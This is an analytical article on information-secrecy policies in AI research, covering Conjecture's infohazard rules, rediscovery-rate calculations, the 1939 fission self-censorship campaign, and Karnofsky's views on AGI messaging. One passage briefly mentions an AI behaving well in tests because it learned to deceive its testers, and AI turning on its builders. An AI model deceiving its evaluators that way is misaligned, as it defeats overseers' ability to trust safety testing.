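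The Lightcone commenter also worried about Leahy's role. If he alone knew every secret, he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with, and research teams would have to wait whenever he was busy. The commenter proposed that two people should know everything and that the coordinator should meet deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing private information, two days for adding a collaborator to a secret project, and five working days for an opinion on changing a level.

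In 2023, two anonymous critics argued that employees who could not see much of Conjecture's work could not judge whether the company was adding to the danger from AI. They also believed that its leadership could overturn the policy at any time. Conjecture called their critique, which covered much else, a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point.

Conjecture's reason for having a coordinator was that whoever was steering the company needed to know what it was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone. That is a reason for at least one person to know everything, but it doesn't rule out a second. Adding a second person who was 95% reliable would reduce the chance of keeping a five-member project secret from 77% to 74%, which seems a small loss of secrecy in exchange for a check on the chief executive.

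### Ideas that nobody tests

Beren, who had worked at Conjecture, favoured keeping dangerous ideas secret when entering the alignment field, but turned against the practice after seeing it up close. Beren's essay discusses the field in general and does not single out Conjecture's policy.

Beren often heard people describe an idea of theirs as "super infohazardous" and later learned what the idea was. Many of these ideas had been in the public literature for several years, with very mixed evidence that they worked. The inventors had not found this out because they did not intend to pursue their ideas, so they saw no reason to search the literature or run an experiment. They then overestimated how easy it is to think of dangerous ideas.

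Prestige made this worse, because a person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can examine the idea to check the claim. Conjecture had tried to prevent this by writing that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status", and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But in Beren's experience, senior people saw more of the secret material, and working on a secret project showed that someone was trusted.

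Conjecture's procedure offered little protection against these errors. The four questions Leahy and the project lead discussed did not include whether the idea was new or whether anyone had tested it. They could have asked one well-read colleague to check, without telling anyone else. Beren doubted that trusted insiders could do this for the whole field, because they would be overwhelmed with requests, but that is less of a problem within one small company.

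Beren proposed that nobody should call an idea infohazardous without strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works in real systems at scale, is not reasonably well known and would not help safety work. A researcher who replied thought this too strict, because an insight into a future kind of AI might achieve nothing in today's systems and still matter a great deal. Before anyone had built a rocket, the work that led to rocket fuel would have done nothing to improve the best aeroplanes. This researcher preferred to ask whether others would soon publish the idea anyway. If so, an alignment researcher could often keep it private and work on something else.

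The objection is sound, but so is Beren's complaint about feedback, and Conjecture nearly made the same complaint itself. In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture criticised itself for polishing its work too long and resolved to publish faster, including work that was "sometimes even stupid", so that others could correct it. It exempted infohazards, so the ideas it considered most important to handle correctly would receive the least criticism.

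### EleutherAI and Anthropic

Before Conjecture, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that did its research in public chat channels and released its language models for anyone to download. Its supporters argued that the main danger of such models came from the knowledge that they were possible and that making them larger made them better. This knowledge was already public, so they thought releasing a model would do little further harm and help alignment researchers study it.

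EleutherAI did not publish everything. Leahy said it had always weighed the pros and cons of each publication and would not, for example, release a model of unprecedented size. But dangerous ideas were difficult to handle in a community that worked in the open, because many people might have seen an idea before anyone considered whether they should. He presented Conjecture's default of nondisclosure as a way to gain time for that decision, since publication is irreversible.

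Anthropic also decides case by case, but privately. It generally does not publish research meant mainly to make AI more capable. In 2023 a forum reader asked whether Anthropic was withholding the right research. A Stanford laboratory had just published Hyena, a neural network design meant to handle much longer texts with less computation. Its designers credited progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and cited several findings that Anthropic's researchers had published as safety work.

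An Anthropic researcher replied that the company did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe. Weighing benefit against risk can catch a case like Hyena, which a rule based on subject areas would miss. But outsiders cannot tell how often the review blocks a paper.

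More recently, Anthropic has begun publishing reports on the risks of its models under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It removes sensitive details, such as those about training methods, and aims to have independent outside parties review the reports. However, the reports do not show which research ideas Anthropic has withheld.

### Has anyone followed Conjecture?

In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture wrote that many people and organisations had praised its policy, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. It knew of only one that had done so privately. MIRI had announced its own policy of nondisclosure by default four years earlier, so Conjecture's claim about public commitments is accurate only if "similar" means a detailed set of rules like Conjecture's.

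Conjecture's policy gained its first public follower within months. In *Orthogonal*, which announced a new alignment group in April 2023, Leake called Conjecture's document a "sensible precedent" for sharing information internally. For sharing with outside readers, Leake considered unlisted posts, which people can read only with the link, a reasonable default. This was a founder's statement of intent, without the procedures or penalties that made Conjecture's policy binding.

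Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that every new project starts at the highest level of privacy and that anyone who wants to lower the level has to make the case. That is a stricter default than Conjecture's, which made new work secret only if it might conceivably advance AI. Apollo also weighs the likely benefits and risks before running an experiment, so it can avoid producing some dangerous results. It did not say who decides whether to lower a level or what happens to someone who leaks.

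METR, which measures what AI models can do, gave a fuller account of its methods in *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026). METR uses six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

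However, METR mainly protects what developers and governments tell it, rather than ideas for building better AI, and it publishes much of its own methodology. Conjecture's remark is therefore out of date if it refers to written secrecy rules in general, but none of these later groups has published a procedure for handling capability ideas as complete as Conjecture's.

METR's rules also limit what its staff can say about AGI prospects. Staff may discuss specific published results, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no laboratory has a model close to being able to do a certain task. Even a denial can reveal something, because a person who knows which models METR has seen can work out what must be true of the others. The restriction is reasonable for an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but it means some of the people who know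 most about unreleased models cannot speak freely about how far AI has come.

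## Does withholding a capability idea slow AI development?

The secrecy rules at MIRI and Conjecture are based on the assumption that AGI will arrive later if an organisation keeps a capability idea to itself. For most ideas the delay is probably short, because many other people are looking for them and AGI depends on much more than any one idea. A rough calculation shows which ideas might be exceptions.

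### How long a secret lasts

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train neural networks faster and tells nobody. N other groups work on similar problems, and each would find the idea at a rate of r per year. If they work independently, their combined rate is N × r per year, so the average wait until one of them finds it is 1/(N × r) years.

In an example with invented numbers, if five groups (N = 5) each find the idea at a rate of 0.4 per year (r = 0.4), their combined rate is 2 per year and the secret lasts six months on average. The actual wait varies a lot. The chance that nobody has found the idea after t years is e^(−N × r × t), which is 61% after three months and 14% after a year.

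Withholding a capability idea for six months delays AGI by less than six months, because teams without the idea go on buying chips, collecting data and trying other methods, some of which may do the same job. When the idea comes out, they can apply it to everything they have built in the meantime. If AGI were delayed by a tenth of the time the idea was withheld, six months of secrecy would delay it by about two and a half weeks. Nobody has measured this fraction. It would be close to zero for a small saving in computing costs, and close to one for an insight that every route to AGI required.

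Nonlinear, a charity incubator, summarised the forum literature on information hazards before starting its own projects. It recommends asking similar questions about how "potent" the information is, meaning how large an effect it could have, and about its "counterfactual rarity", which depends on how many other people already have it or soon will.

A researcher usually has to guess at both, and the average delay obscures the ideas that matter most. Suppose nine out of ten secrets would come out after six months and the tenth after twenty years. The average delay is then almost two and a half years, and the tenth secret accounts for four-fifths of it. A secrecy policy could therefore achieve something even if keeping nearly all of the secrets were pointless. Twenty years is an upper limit, though, because the secret causes no further delay once somebody has built AGI without it.

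Forum readers who discussed Beren's essay on infohazards disagreed about how many ideas are this rare. One gave the example of Claude Shannon's theory of information, which this reader thought had surprised almost everyone who worked on communication. Several groups, by contrast, were close to inventing the transistor. Another reader replied that Shannon was among the first to face the problem of sending encrypted messages over noisy lines, and that somebody else would soon have solved it. The first reader thought that rare ideas differed from common ones in whether people could see that there was a problem to solve. By that test most capability ideas are common, since every AI company knows that it wants faster training.

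The calculation also assumes that the next group to find the idea publishes it. If all five groups keep it secret, each has to find it separately. On average, the first still finds it after six months, but the last takes 5.7 years. This secrecy keeps slower groups behind for years but delays the first AGI much less.

### What the secret costs alignment researchers

Colleagues who work on alignment also go without the idea. Suppose there are 100 of them and it would have made their work 5% more productive. Over six months they lose two and a half person-years of work. But AGI arrives two and a half weeks later, which gives the same 100 people about five more person-years, so the secret is worth keeping. If the idea would have made them 20% more productive, they lose ten person-years and still gain only about five, so withholding it is a net loss.

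How long the idea stays secret doesn't affect whether withholding it is worthwhile, because keeping it secret twice as long doubles both the gain and the loss. The researcher has to compare the percentage of the delay that carries over to AGI with the percentage by which the idea would speed up alignment work. A trick that only makes training cheaper helps most alignment researchers very little, so withholding it makes sense even if that delays AGI by only a few days. A tool for seeing what happens inside a network may help them a great deal.

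A researcher who withholds an idea can reduce the loss by telling a few trusted colleagues, but this raises the risk of leaks. Secrecy also requires approvals and locked folders, and it prevents some conversations between colleagues. Many of these burdens are the same whether the secret lasts three weeks or three years, so they alone can outweigh the benefit of withholding an idea that somebody else will publish next month.

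### The unilateralist's curse

A secret can also end because one of the people who know it decides to publish. Suppose ten people have each found a dangerous idea, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their account, it arises even when everyone is unbiased and wants what is best for all, because the most optimistic person can publish without the others' agreement.

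In their fuller model, each person estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If a harmful action's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Auctions have the same structure, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the object is worth.

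The obvious remedy is for people to consult each other, but discussing a dangerous idea may itself do the harm. People who cannot consult each other can instead require a larger margin of safety before acting. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action should look better than neutral by 0.54 standard deviations if two people could take it, and by a full standard deviation if four could. People can also agree to follow a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act on the result. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority will be wrong only about once in 7,000 votes. A real vote would be much less reliable, because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

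The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, as under Conjecture's unanimity rule for secret projects. If ten members each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless idea dangerous, the idea stays secret about 65% of the time. A unanimity rule therefore guards against rash publication but makes needless secrecy more likely.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support them, since mavericks who defied their contemporaries have often done a lot of good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes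 better than the failures, and that scholars in past ages were probably too deferential for other reasons, so a push towards acting alone did them good. Scientists today, by contrast, win prizes for being first. This answer is fairly strong for capability ideas, because a researcher who publishes an important one can expect citations and job offers.

A shared policy would at least replace many private judgements with one. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for such a policy in *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020). Conjecture's 2022 rules specified who decides what can be shared but gave little guidance on which ideas are dangerous.

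### Research that helps both alignment and capabilities

The comparison is closest for interpretability research. In early 2023, some alignment researchers worried that H3, a new network design, was a capability advance that had come out of interpretability work. According to a participant in the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, that worry was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a post on whether to publish interpretability research at all. The participant thought H3 itself should not change anyone's mind much.

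*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) concludes that publication should be decided case by case, depending mainly on how easily the work advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. It recommends showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing work with low capabilities potential widely.

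Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about whether anyone can tell insights that help alignment from those that help capabilities. One argued that current interpretability is harmless only because it is not yet good. Understanding AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, well enough to rewrite it by hand as ordinary code would help people build stronger systems, and this commenter thought alignment required that level of understanding. The commenter compared neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs, and expected that people would often learn which insights had favoured capabilities only years after publication.

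Other readers thought the likely harm was small. Very few people work on interpretability and very many work on capabilities, so a published result adds proportionally much more to interpretability. One reader added that someone is unlikely to make training more efficient by accident, since many people are trying to and find it difficult. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something in any case, and would rather they published interpretability research than their current work.

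The forum writer 1a3orn, quoted by another commenter, made the most concrete case for openness. 1a3orn argued that interpretability will succeed through software tools that thousands of people use, complain about and improve, as they have improved other programming libraries, and that secrecy would prevent this. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Six months is more than ten times the delay from withholding an average idea in the invented example above. If good tools were worth that much, the case for keeping them secret would be very weak.

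Some evidence suggests that studying neural networks helps people improve them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to each other, with many fundamental improvements. But it adds that much of this study may have been informal analysis by people looking for improvements, rather than the structured research that alignment groups usually publish. It is therefore unclear how much a typical alignment paper contributes to such improvements.

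Beren's essay criticising the overuse of infohazard claims is partly about the rediscovery rate. Beren compares capabilities research to an efficient market, in which so many people search for profitable ideas that few good ones remain. When a simple idea seems untried, Beren thinks it is more likely that some doctoral student tried it, it failed, and no journal would publish the failure. Alignment is a much smaller field and loses more when its members cannot build on each other's work. Beren had seen concern about infohazards discourage people from sharing machine learning papers that were already public.

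Beren also objects to picturing science as a small trusted group solving the problem in secret. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could not have done it if physicists had shared theirs only with professors at a few elite universities. Most of the people behind today's AI were not yet experts in 2012, when the AlexNet image-recognition system started the current boom. Beren still accepts the concept of an infohazard, and says that someone who finds a completely new way to make training 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

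An alignment researcher who replied to Beren agreed that people misjudge these things, but thought the most dangerous AI work in the world probably came from obscure theoretical neuroscientists, whose models do nothing impressive yet. In this researcher's view, each neuroscientist may have worked out one piece of how the brain produces intelligence, and nobody could learn how much that piece matters by testing it on current systems.

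The same researcher advises withholding an idea that others will soon publish anyway. Secrecy then gains little time, but alignment researchers also wait only a short time for the idea, and the researcher has wasted no effort on it if it turns out to be wrong. This is good advice for somebody who works alone and has other projects, but less good for an organisation that would have to classify the idea, restrict access and police the restriction. Beren was writing mainly about organisations and social circles like that.

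Beren and the critic are describing different kinds of ideas. Beren is probably right about ordinary training tricks, and the critic is probably right about the rare insight that nobody yet knows how to test. But people may feel equally sure of both kinds, and they can be bad at telling them apart for years without finding out, because a withheld idea produces no results.

### When AI systems have the ideas

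AI systems now generate research ideas, so most secrets don't last as long. If AI raises each group's rate of discovery tenfold in the example above, from 0.4 to 4 per year, the average secret lasts 18 days instead of six months, and keeping it delays AGI by less than two days. The real effect may be smaller because somebody still has to find out which suggestions work, and having more suggestions doesn't provide the computing power needed for large experiments.

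Groups that use the same AI models no longer come up with ideas independently. When a researcher gets an idea from a widely sold model, a competitor who asks it a similar question may get the same answer the same day. A withheld idea is likely to stay secret longer if it depends on something competitors lack, such as unpublished experimental results, or if it is the kind of idea current models rarely produce.

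The leading companies may already know some of the ideas that outsiders withhold. Daniel Tan suggested in May 2026 that labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that outsiders do not see. They presumably have an even larger store of capability ideas, which they have stronger commercial reasons to hide. If the leading companies already have an idea, an outsider who keeps it secret delays only the companies that are behind.

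Procedures like Conjecture's would also struggle with the number of ideas. An infohazard coordinator can spend an afternoon discussing one researcher's worrying idea, but not each of several hundred that AI agents produced overnight. As ideas stay secret for less time, overhead makes up more of the burden of secrecy, so it makes sense to drop the procedure for ordinary ideas and keep it for the few that look both powerful and hard to find.

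### Fission and the request for silence

Nuclear physicists faced the same decision about whether to withhold an idea in 1939, and historians have their letters and telegrams. Chemists in Berlin had found in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or perhaps a bomb.

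The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

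In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that it might become necessary to stop publishing, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan. On 16 March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The same day, the Columbia physicists submitted their own papers on the same discovery to a journal.

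The coincidence fits the rediscovery model, even though few groups were competing. Weart found that only Columbia was doing an experiment similar to the French one. Two groups were enough because both had learned from the news of fission what to look for. The French mistakenly believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, which made them keener to publish first.

A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released, and that number was still unpublished. Germany had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he agreed to abide by a majority decision and asked the journal to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep submitting papers, so that journals could certify who was first, but that the journals wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange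 manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be sponsoring, or that private manuscripts could be kept out of Germany. An American news service had also wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had made the French discovery first, so the secret already seemed lost.

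This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Nearly everyone who could have published had agreed to wait, but one group's disagreement was enough to end the silence. Columbia released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Weart reports that the estimate led George Thomson to warn the British government and three German physicists to write to their ministries.

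### Censorship and the graphite measurement

American physicists tried again in 1940, after the war had begun, and had more success. The government let them decide what to publish. Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

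In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Other physicists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors and arranged for a committee of physicists to read every paper on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Leaving the decision to each author had not been enough, because people cannot choose to withhold a dangerous idea if, like the two Berkeley physicists, they do not know it is dangerous.

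Szilard recognised that silence was a sacrifice for young physicists without a reputation, and suggested paying them extra. *niplav's shortform* outlines a modern equivalent for capability ideas, called "Bad IDEA", in which researchers write up a dangerous idea, make a cryptographic record of the text and earn a reward for not publishing it. The scheme's proposers think its advantages outweigh its drawbacks for AI, but probably not for biosecurity.

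In 1940, Fermi and a colleague measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The result was low enough for graphite to work as a moderator, the material that a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side. German physicists later measured a higher value, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

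Later research makes that less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) used modern data to recalculate both sides' results for how readily graphite captures neutrons, measured in millibarns. The correct figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Fermi got 3.0 in April 1940, almost certainly because experimental errors happened to bring him close to it, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Walther Bothe in Germany got 7.5, which was below the limit of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated for a working reactor.

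Bothe's figure was too high partly because the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was very short of coke, the raw material of graphite, and had no source as clean as the petroleum coke that American physicists found in Pennsylvania. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that a material they could not make would work. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3.0 for pure carbon.

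Their account also describes American and German scientists reaching the same puzzle at almost the same time, despite secrecy. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite samples within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities in the ash, and both found far less than they should have. Szilard in America and Hanle in Germany each suspected that boron was escaping during the burning.

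### What the physicists' silence achieved

MIRI commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to study whether Szilard's case held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the study, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though they may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. It also concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

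The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he considered the campaign for self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution, because it created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Control of the system passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but it continued. Wellerstein also observed that the failed campaign had started other physicists thinking about weapons, an attention hazard that Szilard created by asking for silence.

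In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the best-known American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research by then, so the letter may have changed little. But his inference was correct, and he made it using only what he could find in a library. AI companies that suddenly stop publishing on a promising method likewise risk revealing that they are working on it.

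Even a well-kept secret can quickly lose its value once people know that what it conceals is possible. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out what an official public report on the atomic bomb project had left out. According to Physics Today (2012), they "extrapolated into dangerous territory" and had compiled their notes into a book manuscript by early 1946.

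Secrecy also hurt American science. Vannevar Bush, who had led the push to build the bomb, warned President Truman about this in September 1945, in a passage that Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Bush wrote that America could hide its science from Russia only by hiding it from most of its own scientists. He thought that under a closed system, Russian spies would still learn a good deal from American research, while Americans would learn little from Russia's.

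### Where the comparison with fission fails

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) advises readers to treat the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

The physicists wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and most of them were soon helping the Allies build it. Szilard worked on the first reactor. Their secrecy succeeded if it left the Allies ahead, whereas people who withhold capability ideas because they fear unaligned AGI gain nothing if a different company builds it first. The physicists' secrecy also had to last only until the war ended in 1945, but delaying AGI is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to make it safer.

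Fission research was also far easier to censor. Almost every important American physics paper passed through the office of one journal editor, and a small committee could read all the papers on uranium. AI researchers put papers and code online themselves, and many thousands of people in competing companies and countries could have the next idea. They also don't share an enemy, as the physicists did. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship plan six months earlier, and accepted it only because he felt physicists were by then practically at war.

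A shortage of materials held the German nuclear project back more than any missing measurement did. AI developers face a comparable shortage of advanced chips, which is one reason to expect that withholding an idea delays AGI by much less than the time the idea stays secret. But the Americans needed a wartime priority order and months of work to make enough graphite, whereas a company that already has the chips can try a newly published training method within days. A capability idea that gets out may therefore spread faster than anything Szilard tried to suppress.

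## Does talk about AGI speed up the race to build it?

Withholding a capability idea usually delays progress only a little. People who played down AGI prospects feared instead that vivid talk of what AGI could do would persuade companies and governments to build it. Szilard's request for silence in 1939 similarly set other physicists thinking about bombs. The history of AI gives this fear some support. When few investors or scientists took AGI seriously, people who did helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. There is much less evidence that public warnings speed up the race today.

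### How a warning can recruit a competitor

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives an example of the problem in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). You want a friend to care about the risks of AI, so you plan to tell them that AI could become very powerful within our lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. Your friend has no reason to care about the danger until they believe AI could become that powerful, so you start by telling them how powerful it could be.

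Talk about AGI can speed up the race to build it because AGI's power is easier to understand than its danger. People who grasp the power first may decide that a group or country they like must build AGI before anyone else, and then help it do so as fast as possible.

Karnofsky says the friend has adopted the "competition frame", in which the main question is who builds powerful AI. In the "caution frame", the main worry is that a furious race leaves everyone worse off, either because AI develops dangerous goals and defeats humanity or because people racing for power lock in their own values. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone worried about competition might speed up an AI lab with wise leaders or call for more AI investment in democracies. Someone worried about a race would discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI and try to build trust between the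 major powers. Karnofsky has some sympathy with both frames but fears that people will overrate competition by default.

National security officials worried him most. He thought they worked in a culture preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and cared comparatively little about dangers to the whole world. An official who hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that their own country has to build it first.

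Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give examples. His discretion is understandable, but without examples nobody else can check how often it happened or whether the people involved would have joined the race anyway.

He named two kinds of message that he would rather people did not spread in isolation: that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, and that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. A vague warning can set off the same rush, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". The warning can also lose its effect if people have heard only about the dangers that are easiest to understand, because they may watch engineers fix those and decide that it is safe to develop AI at full speed.

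### Why Karnofsky still rejected silence

Karnofsky thought that, on balance, the world would be worse if nobody had tried to raise awareness of AI risk. There might be more time before anyone built dangerous AI, but there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and almost no community working on them. He therefore decided to keep spreading messages widely, though he had been tempted to stop doing so except with people he knew well.

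He wanted people to hear the whole argument instead. If an AI could turn on the people who built it, building it first doesn't protect them, so this message encourages racing much less than saying only that AI is powerful. He also wanted people to understand that an AI might behave well in tests because it had learned to deceive its testers, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they release a powerful system. He aimed for listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which he thought was more likely if they heard from the same person repeatedly than if they saw one viral post.

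Karnofsky had taken precautions in his earlier series, *The Most Important Century*. He thought a title about a century would be less exciting to the people he worried about than one that suggested a shorter period. He raised the danger of misaligned AI before he discussed how soon transformative AI might arrive, and ended the series with an essay against being too eager to act. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to be sure he had judged all this correctly.

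These precautions also slow the spread of the warning. One reader preferred a shorter message, that building powerful AI too quickly could be dangerous and society should fund a lot of safety research first. The reader would have dropped the word "incautiously", which makes sense because almost every developer believes it is the careful one. The reader also thought more detail would do more harm than good by making the message spread more slowly. Karnofsky's approach seems better suited to a series of meetings with an official than to a campaign to reach millions of people.

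Another reader, who posted about AI risk on LinkedIn, noted that everyone there was already seeing many posts about ChatGPT. This reader therefore no longer thought it likely that a post about safety would reveal AI's potential to someone who would then decide to speed up AI research. Karnofsky's mechanism applies only to people who do not yet know that AI could be powerful. There were many such people in 2010, but few investors or ministers can have been among them by 2026.

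### Politics and careless arguments

Some reasons for staying quiet about AGI have little to do with a race. One is that AI risk could become partisan. If voters and officials associate warnings about AGI with a political faction they dislike, they may reject the warnings regardless of the evidence.

There are signs of this in the United States. In October 2026 Vice President J.D. Vance compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Many of his party's voters remember that response as an overreaction. A few weeks earlier, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he acknowledged that AI had risks but said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to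 regulate them, and called this "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives. Independent researchers would not have reduced that suspicion by saying less, because the companies would then have made up an even larger share of those giving warnings. The argument for saying less is stronger for speakers already identified with one party, who may do more good by helping someone from the other party to speak.

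Another reason to stay quiet is that bad arguments can discredit good ones. Karnofsky thought that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do harm, if only by associating important ideas with being annoying. A reader pointed out, and Karnofsky agreed, that people who hear about one detailed route to disaster may think the whole problem is solved once engineers block that route, or may dismiss the whole case if a detail proves wrong, even though the case never depended on it. People who raise alarms too early can also lose credibility. But careless versions of the argument are already circulating, and experts who keep quiet cannot correct them.

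### A model in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model that seems to support secrecy. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

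A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level if the others keep theirs the same.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. What they know about each other's capabilities, and their own, changes how they behave:

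- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. A team that cut its safety slightly would win a little more often, but this gain would only balance the extra risk in the half of cases it was going to win anyway.

- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that figure. A team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions, while a team with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% risk. The stronger team always wins, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

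- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. A leader who is ahead by 0.6 sets its safety at 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk. If it were any more careful, the other team could win by abandoning nearly all its own precautions, and would prefer to do so. The average risk is 42%.

The following table gives the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 2.

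| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowing nothing about any team's capability, including their own, is always at least as safe for teams as knowing something. But once teams know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' can reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing information in some situations and keeping it secret in others. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

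The result has little bearing on public warnings, because the information in the model is about the teams' capabilities. Every team already knows that skimping on safety can cause a disaster and wants to avoid one, so none of them can learn anything from a warning that AGI is dangerous. A company's announcement that it has beaten its competitors on a test, or a leak about a rival's progress, is much closer to the information in the model.

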